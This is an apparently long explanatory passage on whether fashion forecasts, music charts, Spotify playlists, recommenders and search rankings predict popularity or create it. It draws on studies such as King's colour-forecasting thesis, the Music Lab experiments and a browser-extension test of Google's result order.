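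Dyeing gives companies another reason to choose the same colours. When a retailer wants a new colour, a laboratory has to develop a dye recipe and make a sample, called a lab dip. King reports that this cost about £800 and took up to four weeks. One retailer she studied spent more than £350,000 on lab dips in a year. The thread, zips and buttons have to match too, and a single collection may contain 200 pieces. Numbered colour standards, such as Pantone's, let a designer order an exact shade from a mill overseas without sending a sample. But orders still go more smoothly if suppliers have prepared for the colour, and they prepare for the colours they expect to sell. A retailer may therefore benefit from following a forecast even if it considers the forecast no better than a guess.

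Buyers also worry about being wrong alone. Suppose a buyer gives ochre a 55% chance of selling well and coral, the forecasters' choice, 50%. She may well order coral, because if it fails, her rivals will have the same unsold jumpers and her manager will blame the market, whereas her manager would blame her if ochre failed. King quotes a coordinator at the American department store Saks Fifth Avenue who subscribed to several forecasters to make sure "everybody is on the same wavelength".

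### Inside two British retailers

King studied what retailers did with the forecasts they bought. She followed a supermarket from late 2004 to early 2007 and a high-street chain from 2006 to 2007, both among Britain's largest clothing retailers, and returned to them in 2010. She also interviewed forecasters, designers and retailers, took part in a commercial forecaster's colour panel, and examined two archives of old forecasts.

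The supermarket subscribed to seven forecasting services and built its first colour boards entirely from them. The high-street chain used forecasts sparingly. It spent about £10,000 a season on trend books but up to £30,000 on trips to cities such as Paris, New York and Los Angeles, and its designers added many ideas of their own. For summer 2007, they began with sixteen colour themes and cut them to two for each brand. Both retailers rejected difficult colours that might not sell, even if they were fashionable.

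Other companies' use of forecasts varied just as much. A designer at Top Shop vowed never to look at forecasting material, while Next used forecast colours and its own in roughly equal shares. King concluded that commercial colour forecasters had limited influence in most cases and that cheap mass-market retailers relied on them most.

She may have underestimated their indirect influence. The high-street chain's staff went to trade fairs, and its shirt buyers took colour ideas straight from the mills, which use forecasts themselves. A retailer that ignores the trend books can still end up with much the same colours. King also quotes Sharon Graubard, chief trend analyst at the online forecaster Stylesight, who thought many predictions were self-fulfilling. If you tell clients that something will be big, Graubard said, "you will probably make it so". Her company sold forecasts, so her remark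 is hardly neutral evidence. Still, a forecaster could have little effect on Top Shop and a large one on supermarkets.

### How accurate are colour forecasts?

People in the industry usually put the figure at 80%. King traced that number to a 1987 book by Perna and heard similar estimates from forecasters she interviewed. In 2007, Cassidy put the figure nearer 50%. King found almost no data behind either number, and adopted 80% for her thesis only because it was the majority view.

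The Mix, a London forecaster whose founder also gave the figure of 80%, was the only one King found that compared its past palettes with other sources. It used the colours on show at trade fairs, which are largely other people's forecasts, so a forecaster could do well on this test even in a year when shoppers disliked every colour.

Forecasters also revise their predictions. Peclers published 42 colours for the winter of 2006/07 and kept only 25 of them on an update card issued closer to the season. Across the archives, King found that such updates changed 40% to 70% of the colours. If Peclers was right to drop the 17 colours, its original palette was at most 60% accurate, so a figure of 80% could apply only to the later version. Many retailers would already have placed their orders before the update came out.

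An accuracy rate also depends on how easy the predictions were. Black, white, grey and navy sell every year, and the two palettes King compared for winter 2009/10 consisted entirely of these core colours. Fashionable colours can also last for several seasons: petrol blue appeared in Peclers' palettes from summer 2005 to summer 2007. Someone who repeated last year's colours would therefore get many right, and a forecaster should beat that score before claiming foresight. King had hoped to find regular colour cycles that would make forecasting easier, but found none in the archives.

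King compared two forecasters' palettes for summer 2009 with designers' collections and thought 80% a reasonable rule of thumb. Both forecasters had predicted the season's bright orange, yellow and green, but both seem to have missed its cobalt blue. The comparison covered only one season, and designers are not independent judges. King cites an industry claim that some buy forecasts and would never admit it. Matthew Williamson admitted to consulting trend agencies but said he then went in the opposite direction, as Palacio-Vera's hermits do.

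### Why sales figures don't settle it

Retailers judge a colour by its sell-through, the share of stock sold, usually at full price. At King's supermarket this was almost 95% for basic clothes in core colours and at most 75% for most other stock. At the high-street chain the figures were about 80% and 30 to 40%. King links these rates to forecast accuracy, partly because total sell-through, including discounted items, was around 80%, similar to the accuracy figure for forecasts. That similarity means little, because sell-through is a share of garments and accuracy is a share of predictions. She also writes that the supermarket marked down more of its stock than the chain did, which is hard to reconcile with its higher full-price sales.

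Even perfect sales records can't show what would have sold if a shop had ordered different stock. Suppose a shop orders 800 turquoise jumpers because of a forecast, and only 200 coral ones. It sells 560 of the turquoise and 180 of the coral. The forecast looks right because turquoise outsold coral by about three to one, but the shop sold 90% of its coral jumpers and only 70% of its turquoise ones. Even this doesn't prove that coral was more popular, because those 180 jumpers may have gone to the few people who love coral. The records also contain nothing about demand for ochre, which the shop never ordered.

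Retailers can make this gap in the evidence permanent. Both of King's retailers said they would probably not reuse a colour that had sold badly, even though the weather or an ugly cut might have been to blame. Once they dropped the colour, no new sales could correct the mistake. The high-street chain looked only at its 20 best and 20 worst sellers, in ten shops, and its senior colourist said he had never changed a palette because of sales data.

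A large chain could learn more by sending mostly turquoise jumpers to a random half of its shops and mostly coral ones to the rest, at the same price and with the same display. The difference in sales would show how much stock determines what customers buy, but not whether their tastes had changed.

Pantone announces its Color of the Year shortly before the year begins. King's supermarket finished choosing its colours for summer 2006 in early May 2005, and the clothes were due in its shops from January 2006. A colour announced in December 2005 would have come about seven months too late to affect that choice, though it could still have influenced window displays, advertising and any last-minute orders. If a shop on this timetable is full of Pantone's colour in January, Pantone and the shop's buyers most likely picked up the same earlier signals.

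To estimate the effect on sales, a researcher could compare the chosen colour with similar colours in the same products, before and after the announcement, over many years. She would also need stock records, because a jump in sales might only mean that shops had more of the colour to sell. If Pantone tends to choose colours that are already growing in popularity, she would have to compare them with others that were growing equally fast.

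### Pinterest's success rate

Pinterest's forecasts are easier to check than a colour palette because they come with search figures. For its 2026 list of 21 trends, Pinterest measured how searches changed between September 2024 and August 2025, Glodek reports. In the case of "Funhaus", a trend for circus-inspired decoration, searches for "circus interior" rose by 130%, those for "vintage circus aesthetic" by 70% and those for "circus nursery" by 50%.

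A forecast's success rate means little unless readers know which searches had to keep growing for a trend to count as a success. Suppose at least one of three search terms has to grow, and each has an even chance. If the terms are independent, this will happen 87.5% of the time, so a forecaster who picked trends at random would almost match the 88% that Pinterest claimed for its first six years. Related searches tend to rise and fall together, which would lower the 87.5% figure, and Pinterest may well use a stricter rule.

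How accurate a forecast looks also depends on whose data is used to score it. Pinterest's searches for brooch outfits peaked in October 2026, but Google searches for "brooch" had peaked in February. Someone scoring the forecast from Google's data could conclude that the fashion was fading by the summer, just as it was growing on Pinterest. For Funhaus, Glodek's evidence from outside Pinterest was a photograph of the actor Richard E. Grant's dining room, which had bunting and oversized circus masks.

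In December 2026 Pinterest published 21 trends for 2027, drawing on more than 80 billion searches a month and the ideas people save, according to Retail Times' *Pinterest predicts 2027* (2026). The claimed success rate, now covering seven years, had risen to 90%, as Schnaider (2026) reported in *Pinterest revela 21 tendências para 2027*. This is a surprisingly large increase for one added year. If every year counts equally, one more year can lift the average from 88% to 90% only if at least 95% of that year's predictions came true, even allowing for rounding. If the added year was 2026, it still had three weeks left. Pinterest may instead have rescored some earlier forecasts.

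A fair test would fix the search terms and the required growth in advance, and have an outsider check the results against data that Pinterest doesn't control, such as shop sales. It would also need a comparison group of searches that rose just as fast but that Pinterest left off its list. If 85% of those kept growing too, a score of 88% would show very little skill.

Pinterest could measure how much of the growth it causes by choosing some users at random, ranking the forecast trends for them as if it had never published the list, and showing them no related advertising. Any difference between these users and the others would be the effect of promotion on the site. The test would still miss the forecast's influence through shop windows and magazines, which both groups would see.

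### Trends that shoppers refused

The sociologist Herbert Blumer made the best-known argument that the industry discovers fashions more than it dictates them. In a 1969 essay, he described buyers at the Paris fashion shows who competed with one another and kept their choices secret, yet mostly chose the same few dresses out of a hundred or more. He explained this as collective selection, in which buyers and designers immersed in the same world all try to catch a public taste that is only beginning to form. On this view, important people choose a design because they sense that it fits where taste is heading, rather than making it fashionable by choosing it, and those who misjudge this lose money.

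Secrecy at the shows prevented the buyers from copying each other's orders. But they could have read the same magazines and visited the same fabric makers beforehand, which would have led them to similar choices even if no public taste was forming. Blumer's observation therefore fits Rinallo and Golfetto's view about as well as his own.

Failed forecasts are better evidence than successful ones of how far promotion shapes taste. In 1970 *Women's Wear Daily*, the American trade newspaper, and many designers promoted the midi, a calf-length skirt. Shops stocked it, but large numbers of women refused to buy it. Publicity and availability were evidently not enough to create demand. Longer skirts did become common later in the decade, so the midi's promoters may have been wrong mainly about the timing.

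But what counts as a failure is not always clear. Sarah Petit, who teaches at the Fashion Institute of Technology in New York, told 99% Invisible that a more recent attempt to bring back the miniskirt had "flopped totally". A listener commented that she was seeing miniskirts everywhere that season.

Trends can also outlast the experts' expectations. Pascaline Wilhelm, Première Vision's fashion director, told The Business of Fashion that the fashion for neoprene "scuba" fabric had lasted far longer than she expected, which suggests that the fair can't simply decide what people wear. In the same article, a textile consultant for Louis Vuitton said velvet keeps returning because when a velvet jacket sells well, the sales staff ask for another for the next two or three seasons.

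Shoppers can reject a trend, which limits how far forecasters can move them, but forecasters can still have a good deal of influence. If people would have been equally happy with green, rust or plum, the industry could settle on green and nobody would have a reason to reject it. Sarah Owen, a forecaster at WGSN, told 99% Invisible that she found it hard to say whether her company had created a trend or whether it was about to happen anyway. Someone at Stylus, a smaller rival, described paint and textile companies that used its forecasts to choose their colours, and those colours then informed its next forecasts.

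### Faster forecasts and smaller orders

Some retailers avoid committing so early. According to studies that King cites, the Spanish chain Zara committed only 20% of its budget up to six months before a season and spent the rest closer to it. Manufacturers can help by keeping yarn or whole garments undyed until they know which colours are selling. But faster production doesn't always speed up the whole process. The supermarket King studied made some of its clothes on a fast-fashion timetable, yet it still began choosing colours four months earlier than the high-street chain, partly because its American parent company had to approve them.

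Image recognition can shorten the forecasting step. Heuritech, a French company, uses software to label the garments, colours and prints in social media photographs, count how often each appears from week to week, and project the counts forward. This can reveal that people are wearing more burgundy months before sales reports would, and it covers far more people than a forecaster could watch in the street.

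However, the counts measure what people post, and people may post a burgundy coat because a brand paid them to or because the shops had nothing else. Limited choice in the shops distorts the counts more as more retailers buy the data. If they all respond to a rise in burgundy by stocking more of it, the next batch of photographs will contain more burgundy, and the software will count an increase that its earlier data helped cause. The same thing happens when the green forecaster publishes last season's share, but every few weeks instead of once a year.

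Different lead times also make it hard to compare software with human forecasters. A program that predicts next month's colours should be more accurate than a committee that had to choose them two years earlier. A fair comparison would give both the same deadline and the same list of colours, and would also test the simple rule of repeating last year's colours. It would need sales data from shops that had seen neither forecast.

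Shein, the online fashion retailer founded in China, typically starts with 100 to 200 pieces of a new design and reorders the designs that sell. This improves on asking a committee, because shoppers choose among thousands of designs, including many that no forecaster would have backed, and a mistake leaves only a few unsold pieces.

Retailers can still mistake luck for taste when they run small tests. Suppose a retailer lists 100 dresses that shoppers like equally, and each sells 50 on average in its first week. The best seller will probably sell about 68 by chance alone. If the retailer reorders that dress and moves it to the top of the page, its sales may keep climbing, and shoppers will seem to have preferred it all along. If the retailer instead left all 100 dresses where they were for another week, the best seller's sales would probably fall back to about 50.

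## Music: how charts and playlists create hits

One set of sales records isn't enough to tell whether a dress sold out in its first week because of luck. With music, researchers can test for luck by releasing the same unknown songs to several separate audiences and seeing whether the same ones become hits each time. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports such a test with 48 songs and 14,341 people.

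### The Music Lab experiments

Salganik and colleagues built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free. Most visitors came from Bolt, a site popular with young Americans. The songs came from a random sample of bands with paid pages on a music-hosting site. The researchers dropped any band that was touring widely or already had a large following, and a student-radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the rest. Visitors' own answers about which bands they knew were less reliable, since 14% claimed to have heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had made up.

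The site randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". The independent group, a fifth of all visitors, saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the worlds, the menu also showed how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts began at zero, and each world developed separately. Visitors who clicked on a song heard it play, gave it between one and five stars, and then decided whether to download it.

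The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, like a chart.

The counts strongly affected which songs people tried. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that in the grid version, about 20% of visitors listened to whichever song was most popular when they arrived, and about 7% to a song of average popularity. In the chart version, the figures were almost 50% and about 5%.

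The researchers measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. It is the average gap in market share between two randomly chosen songs, divided by twice the average share. It would be 0 if all songs had equal downloads and close to 1 if one song had nearly all of them. The coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the grid worlds and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the chart worlds, and was 0.19 in the second experiment's independent group. Seeing what others had chosen made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so.

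To measure unpredictability, the researchers calculated the difference in each song's share of downloads between two worlds. A song with 6% of downloads in one world and 2% in another would score four percentage points for that pair. They averaged these differences over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all 48 songs. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent group in half at random and did the same calculation. In both experiments, the worlds differed from each other more than the halves did, even though the songs and the kinds of people were the same. More market research before the launch could not have removed this uncertainty, because it came from the order in which people happened to arrive and what the first few downloaded.

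The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the chart than with the grid, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The audience also changed, from 36% female to 74%. And because the researchers changed the layout and the order of the songs together, it is impossible to tell how much of the extra inequality came from the chart's information and how much from people not scrolling down.

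### How far quality limited success

Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its share of downloads in the independent group, where visitors had no information about other people's choices. Quality in this sense reflects those visitors' tastes, not critics' standards. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. In a 2007 New York Times article, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th out of 48 for quality but finished first in one world and 40th in another.

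Among the best songs, small differences in quality went with large differences in success. A record company that saw only one world's chart would therefore overestimate how much better the leading song was. It would also find the result easy to explain afterwards, because people in that world had apparently agreed about what they liked.

Salganik and Watts repeated the chart version with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international. Inequality in the worlds was about the same. Unpredictability seemed lower, possibly because these visitors each listened to about seven songs, twice as many as the first audience, and so missed fewer good ones. Their tastes also differed. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds with the younger audience, but it came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with the new one. The display therefore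 determined how unequal the results were, but the audience's tastes still had a large influence on which songs won.

### Turning the chart upside down

The first experiments showed only true download counts, but for *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts falsified some of them. In this study, 12,207 people used a similar website. Once a real chart had formed, the researchers inverted it in two of the worlds. The most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second swapped with the 47th, and so on. After that, the site counted new downloads accurately and added them to the false totals. Another world kept its true counts for comparison.

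Most of the false rankings partly came true. Weak songs that the researchers had moved up the chart gained more downloads than they would have otherwise, and better songs that they had moved down gained fewer. But the very best songs recovered, so the chart as a whole did not stay upside down. People in these worlds also downloaded fewer songs in total, probably because the false chart led them to try songs they didn't like. A record of hits would not show these missing downloads.

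In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) argued that the false rankings were disappearing. He reanalysed the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped counts. In 20 pairs, the song that lost its high position was the better one, as judged by the independent group. In all 20, the better song then gained on the weaker one in both worlds. The original number one started at the bottom of a long page, but among the later half of visitors it still beat the song that had taken its place, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

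Both accounts can be right, because a false ranking can increase a song's downloads without increasing them enough to keep the song at that rank. According to Van de Rijt, a false lead lasts only if the probability that the next person chooses the leading option is at least as large as that option's share of past choices. In the earlier green example, this means the response R(p) must be at least as large as p.

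His own example shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose only 15% of people would choose song A over song B without any information, but the chart shows A with 95% of past downloads. If people's choices fall halfway between their own inclinations and the chart, 55% of the next visitors will choose A. That is nearly four times as many as would choose it without the chart, but it is less than 95%, so A's share of downloads will fall. It will keep falling towards 15%, the only share at which new choices would match the chart.

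The fall can be slow, since each new download is a smaller part of the total. If the false chart starts with 100 downloads, A will lose its majority after roughly 420 more. Bringing its share down to 25% would take about 6,300. An experiment with a few hundred people in each world can easily end while a false ranking still looks like a success, and in a real market the record company may have made its money by then.

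Van de Rijt found signs of the same correction in the 2006 experiments, where nobody had falsified anything. He compared each world's ranking with the quality ranking, separately for the first and second halves of the downloads. In the grid version, the average correlation rose from about 0.63 to 0.78, almost exactly the figure expected if people had ignored the counts. In the chart version, it rose from about 0.57 to 0.66, short of the 0.75 expected without influence, and it fell in one of the eight worlds. He describes the correction as close to complete, which seems fair for the grid version but optimistic for the chart version.

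This reanalysis concerns the order of the songs. A chart can rank songs correctly and still exaggerate the gaps between them, and van de Rijt does not dispute that it did so here.

To follow a correction from start to finish, he asked 5,068 people to choose one option from each of seven pairs, including two pieces of music, two wallpapers and two film stars running for president. Among people who saw no counts of earlier choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option in each pair. Most participants instead saw false counts showing that option with about 93% of earlier choices. The first hundred people who saw these counts split roughly evenly between the two options. By the end, the majority had shifted to the better-liked option in all seven pairs.

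A smaller group saw only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same one, the system automatically recorded it as the new participant's choice. In this group, the less popular option kept its lead in two of the seven cases, the presidential candidates and a set of environmental ideas. This happened because many participants never saw the alternative and so could not correct the mistake, not because they had become more willing to copy others.

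### What the false chart showed about forecasts

A false chart resembles a false forecast because both lead people to believe that a song will be a hit when it would not otherwise have been one. The experiments show that such a claim can cause some of the success it describes, that the effect depends on the song, and that the best songs are hard to suppress when listeners can still find them.

The experiments provide much less evidence about taste. Most visitors made a single short visit, and at least half of those in the 2006 experiments downloaded nothing. Nobody asked them a year later which songs they still played. The counts also seem to have worked mainly by changing which songs people tried. In the 2006 chart version, people in the worlds downloaded 40% of the songs they listened to and gave an average rating of 3.3 stars, compared with 38% and 3.2 stars in the independent group. The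 counts may have led people to better songs, so even these small differences don't show that popularity made a song sound better.

### Who fills the playlists

A playlist on a streaming service makes people aware of songs and also plays them one after another, without listeners having to choose each one. Music Lab kept these two functions separate. Anybody can make a playlist on Spotify, the largest music streaming service, but a few playlists have most of the audience. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, found that Spotify ran all 25 of the most-followed playlists in 2017 and that its staff chose the songs for 24 of them.

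Spotify's staff add songs to the biggest editorial lists, such as Today's Top Hits, after watching how they perform on smaller ones. Spotify has by then tested a song so relentlessly "that it almost can't fail", according to a Wired article quoted by Aguiar and Waldfogel. For New Music Friday, which has a separate list for each country, staff choose 50 songs per list every week. The songs have usually just come out, so staff have to judge them without any streaming history. Artists and labels can pitch unreleased songs to the editors.

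Software, not editors, fills the Global Top 50 with the 50 songs that people streamed most the day before. Many of its 11.5 million followers in 2017 presumably just played the list without choosing songs, and those streams counted towards the next day's list. A recommender fills personalized lists, such as Discover Weekly, with songs it predicts each listener will like.

The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, also run their own playlists. So does Napster co-founder Sean Parker, whose list is widely credited with making the New Zealand singer Lorde famous. As with K-Hole and normcore, this account doesn't include what would have happened to her without the playlist.

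### What a playlist adds

Songs on Today's Top Hits have far more streams than other songs, but editors add songs they expect to be popular. Comparing listed songs with unlisted ones would therefore overstate the playlist's effect on streams. Aguiar and Waldfogel used several methods to separate that effect from the editors' choice of songs.

For the large editorial lists, they examined how a song's daily streams changed on the day it joined or left. A song's popularity usually changes gradually, so if its streams jump when a playlist with 18.5 million followers adds it, the playlist is probably the cause. They estimated that Today's Top Hits added almost 20 million streams to a typical song, nearly a quarter of the average total for songs on the list. The main weakness of this method is that several playlists may add a song on the same day, so the estimate for one list can include the effects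 of the others.

The researchers compared songs that just made the Global Top 50 with songs that just missed it, a fair comparison because the 50th and 51st songs have almost the same number of streams the day before. Being on the list added about 3 million streams, or 3.3% of the average streams for songs that made it. Even an automatic chart causes some of the popularity it reports, though much less than Today's Top Hits does.

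New Music Friday was harder to study because its songs were new and had no earlier streams to compare with. Aguiar and Waldfogel instead compared how the same song did in countries where it ranked high on the list and countries where it ranked low. But editors in each country could be ranking songs by what they know local listeners like, so the researchers also used differences in rank that had nothing to do with the song itself. Editors tend to favour music from their own country, and countries with large music industries have more of it. A Danish song may therefore rank lower in a large market because more local songs are placed above it. They estimated that first place on the American list added about 14 million streams.

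UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* gives a rate of roughly 0.6 cents a stream. At that rate, 14 million streams would bring in about $84,000 for the artist and label to divide. Spotify published daily streams only for the 200 most popular songs in each country, so the estimates would have missed a modest gain for an obscure song. They also count what one song gained but not what others lost. If people listen to music for the same number of hours whatever is on the list, most of those 14 million streams would otherwise have gone to other songs.

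The effect of an ordinary playlist is much smaller. UNSW BusinessThink describes research by Nils Wlömert, Dominik Papies and Harald van Heerde, who found 200,455 cases in which a song was added to a single playlist and later removed. They compared each song with a similar one that had not been added. On average, streams rose by 8.5% while the song was on the playlist. They rose by 21.6% on the most-followed fifth of playlists and did not rise on the least-followed fifth. This method is less reliable than the comparison at the edge of the Top 50, since a curator may add a song because she knows a tour or an advertisement is coming.

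Part of the gain lasted after a song left the playlist, and its streams stayed about 4% higher than they would otherwise have been. Songs that fitted a list well gained more while they were on it, but songs that fitted badly kept about twice the advantage afterwards. The researchers attribute this to discovery. Someone who follows a list of 1980s rock probably knows most of the obvious songs already, but an unexpected song may be new to her, and she may save it.

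Those extra streams alone don't show that playlists change people's taste. A listener who keeps playing a song after it has left the list may have learned to like it through repeated listening, or the playlist may have introduced her to a song she would have liked anyway.

### When the curator has an interest

Editors who choose songs only by expected success should treat independent and major-label songs with the same prospects alike. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, in *Platform Power Struggle*, tested this with data from 2017 to 2020 and found that Spotify's playlists promoted new independent songs more than the songs' later success justified, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels. The independents' share of new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020.

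The major labels' share of Spotify's royalty payments fell over the same period, and Aguiar and colleagues think the change in promotion helps to explain this. Spotify had an obvious reason to welcome the fall, since depending less on three large suppliers would strengthen its position in negotiations with them. But the test compares Spotify's curators with the majors' curators, and both have a commercial interest in which songs they promote. Some of Spotify's apparent favouritism towards independent songs may therefore reflect the majors' neglect of good ones. Spotify also had more playlist places to fill and used them to test proportionately more independent songs, some of which turned out to be worth promoting.

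Listeners may have benefited from this, since someone who discovers a good band is no worse off if the discovery also helps Spotify in its next negotiation. But the result suggests that a platform can put songs on a playlist not only because it predicts they will succeed but also because it wants them to. Placement adds so many streams that it can help make those songs succeed.

### Discovery Mode

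Spotify announced Discovery Mode in November 2020. It lets a label or artist mark certain songs as a priority, which makes the recommender more likely to play them in particular places, mainly the "radio" stations built around a song or artist and the autoplay that starts when an album ends. The label pays nothing in advance, but under the terms in force in 2025, Spotify kept 30% of the recording royalties from streams in those places. Streams of the same song elsewhere earned the normal rate. Labels and artists cannot use Discovery Mode to buy a place on an editorial playlist, and Spotify says it stops promoting a song if listeners respond badly.

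A label that gives up 30% of its royalties on these streams needs about 43% more of them to break even, because 1 divided by 0.7 is about 1.43. It could break even with fewer if some of the new listeners later sought out the song themselves, because those streams would earn the full royalty.

Labels compete for the same places in Spotify's recommendations. Suppose two similar songs share 1,000 autoplay streams equally and earn 0.6 cents for each, or $3.00 per song. If only one label joins Discovery Mode and its song gets 800 of the streams, it earns $3.36 at the reduced rate of 0.42 cents, and its rival earns $1.20. The rival then has good reason to join, but once both have, each song is back to 500 streams and earns only $2.10. Neither label can gain by leaving on its own, and Spotify pays out $4.20 instead of $6.00 for the same amount of listening.

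US Representatives Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson raised this worry in a 2021 letter to Spotify, warning of a "race to the bottom" on royalties. Whether it has happened depends on how many songs take part and how strongly the recommender favours them. The success of participating songs doesn't show how strong that effect is, because labels choose which songs to enter and probably pick ones they are already promoting in other ways. Spotify could measure the effect by accepting a random half of the songs labels submit and comparing them with the rest.

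The dispute reached the courts in November 2025, when a subscriber filed a proposed class action against Spotify in New York. The subscriber called Discovery Mode a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play a record, and alleged that Spotify presented recommendations as personal when commercial deals had influenced them. Spotify rejected the claims. American broadcasting law requires radio stations to tell listeners when somebody has paid them to play a song, but it was not written for streaming services. Measuring how many streams an undisclosed payment adds does not show whether it wrongs a listener who enjoys the song.

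### Do recommendations narrow what people hear?

Researchers at Spotify and the University of Toronto measured how varied each listener's music is in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020). They placed songs on a kind of map, on which two songs are close together if the same people tend to play both. A listener whose songs sit close together is a specialist, and one whose songs are spread widely is a generalist. Counting artists would miss this difference, since a person can play 50 bands that sound much the same.

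A study of Spotify listeners found that people who relied more on recommendations listened to a narrower range of music. Listeners who broadened their range over time did so by relying less on recommendations and choosing more of their music themselves. People who listened to a wider range were also more likely to become paying subscribers and to stay with Spotify.

All these results are correlations. Someone who wants quiet piano music while she works may both let the recommender run and listen narrowly, without one causing the other. The paper also includes a randomised experiment, which tested how well recommendations worked for different kinds of listeners. They worked better for specialists, but the experiment did not establish that recommendations had made anyone a specialist.

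The clearest causal evidence from Spotify concerns podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), by David Holtz and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some subscribers saw podcast recommendations based on their own listening history, while others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age and sex. Personal recommendations increased podcast streams by about 29%. They also made the average person's listening about 12% less diverse, although listening across all users together became about 6% more diverse.

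These last two results are compatible, because a recommender can narrow what each person hears while widening what people hear as a group. Suppose three people each listen half to comedy and half to news. If a recommender moves one entirely to comedy, another to news and the third to history, each hears less variety, but together they now cover three subjects instead of two. The drop in individual variety gives some support to the worry that people will get stuck in their habits, and the rise in total variety is some evidence against the worry that everybody will end up with the same few hits. However, the experiment measured both changes only against a list of popular podcasts, which pushes everyone towards the same shows.

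The recommendations also changed which podcasts people played from other parts of the app. Their tastes may have begun to change, or they may have been going back to shows they had just discovered. People also listen to podcasts differently from music, usually following a few series for months, whereas they may play 30 songs in an afternoon.

Streaming itself seems to have broadened what people listen to, whatever effect recommenders have. Hannes Datta, George Knox and Bart Bronnenberg tracked people's listening across several music services for *Changing Their Tune* (2018). After people started streaming, they played more music and a wider variety of it, and although the increase shrank over time, much of it remained after six months. This was not a random experiment, because people chose when to start streaming, but the researchers compared them with similar people who had not yet started.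 The likely reason for the increase is price, since trying an unfamiliar album used to cost as much as buying a favourite and costs nothing extra on a streaming service. So even if a recommender narrows what people hear while streaming, they could still hear more variety than when they bought CDs.

Listeners may not know how much a recommender affects them. For *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*, Porcaro and Monaldi (2025) interviewed 21 Italians aged 20 to 48 and found that they often used music services out of routine and had little understanding of how the recommendations worked. One was happy to know three or four bands and have the service suggest similar ones, some of which they found really interesting. The interviews can't measure any effect on what people played, and the interviewers told participants in their opening question that many studies had found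 such an influence. But the findings fit with van de Rijt's experiment, in which some participants saw only what others had picked and had no way of noticing an option that the system had left out.

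## Retail and streaming video: how placement and predicted ratings move choices

Online shops and video services usually put an option further down the page, show a low predicted rating beside it, or recommend it to only some people, rather than leave it out completely. Researchers have measured how much each practice changes what people click, watch or buy.

### Moving a result down one place

Items at the top of a page get more clicks partly because the software puts the items people want most at the top. Suppose the first kettle in an online shop gets 40 clicks and the second gets 15. Some of that gap comes from position, and some from the first kettle being better or cheaper. The causal effect of position is how many more clicks a kettle gets in first place than it would get from the same shoppers in second place. The simplest way to measure it is to show the two kettles in reverse order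 to a random half of visitors.

A shop can test how placement affects choices by rearranging its own pages, but outsiders usually can't. To run such a test from outside, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used a browser extension that rearranged search pages on the user's own computer. Whenever one of their 85 volunteers searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. Some arrangements kept the original order, and others swapped two of the top three results. Further versions hid advertisements and boxes of shopping results. The extension never added anything, and anyone who repeated a search saw the same arrangement.

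The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, when volunteers might have behaved differently because they knew about the study. They also discarded clicks where the extension could not reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

On Google, the first result got 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when it swapped places with the second, and about 16% when it moved to third. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved to third.

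Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so a company that judged its ranking by clicks alone could conclude that any of these orders was correct. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. But Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top of the page than the other results did when the extension put them there, so Google's order was not arbitrary.

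The researchers designed the test with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42bn for favouring its own price-comparison service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rival services down its results and put its own in an eye-catching box. To imitate both changes, the researchers looked at searches that normally brought up a shopping box. Showing the box and any advertisements, and moving the first result down one place, reduced clicks on that result by 66%. This figure is less certain than the others because such searches produced only 3.2% of clicks, roughly 1,500 spread over seven arrangements.

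These results give a lower bound on performative power, a firm's capacity to change behaviour by changing its algorithm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that this power is at least as large as the causal effect of position, provided that what one user sees doesn't affect another's behaviour. Measured by whether a searcher clicks the usual first result, Google's power over these volunteers was at least 0.27, the effect of moving that result to third place. The true figure could be higher, because Google could make bigger changes than the extension did, and because averaging across searches lets gains in some cancel losses in others.

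Google's power over a website also depends on what share of the site's visitors come from Google. In an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a price-comparison site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second. If rearranging the search results cuts those clicks by about 53%, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or roughly 30%, of the site's traffic.

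The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the sample may not be typical, although the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. A bigger uncertainty is how long the effect would last. People click the first result partly because they trust Google to put the best one there. If Google put worse results first in every search for a year, people might learn to scroll further or switch search engines. An experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

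### Near-ties in a ranking

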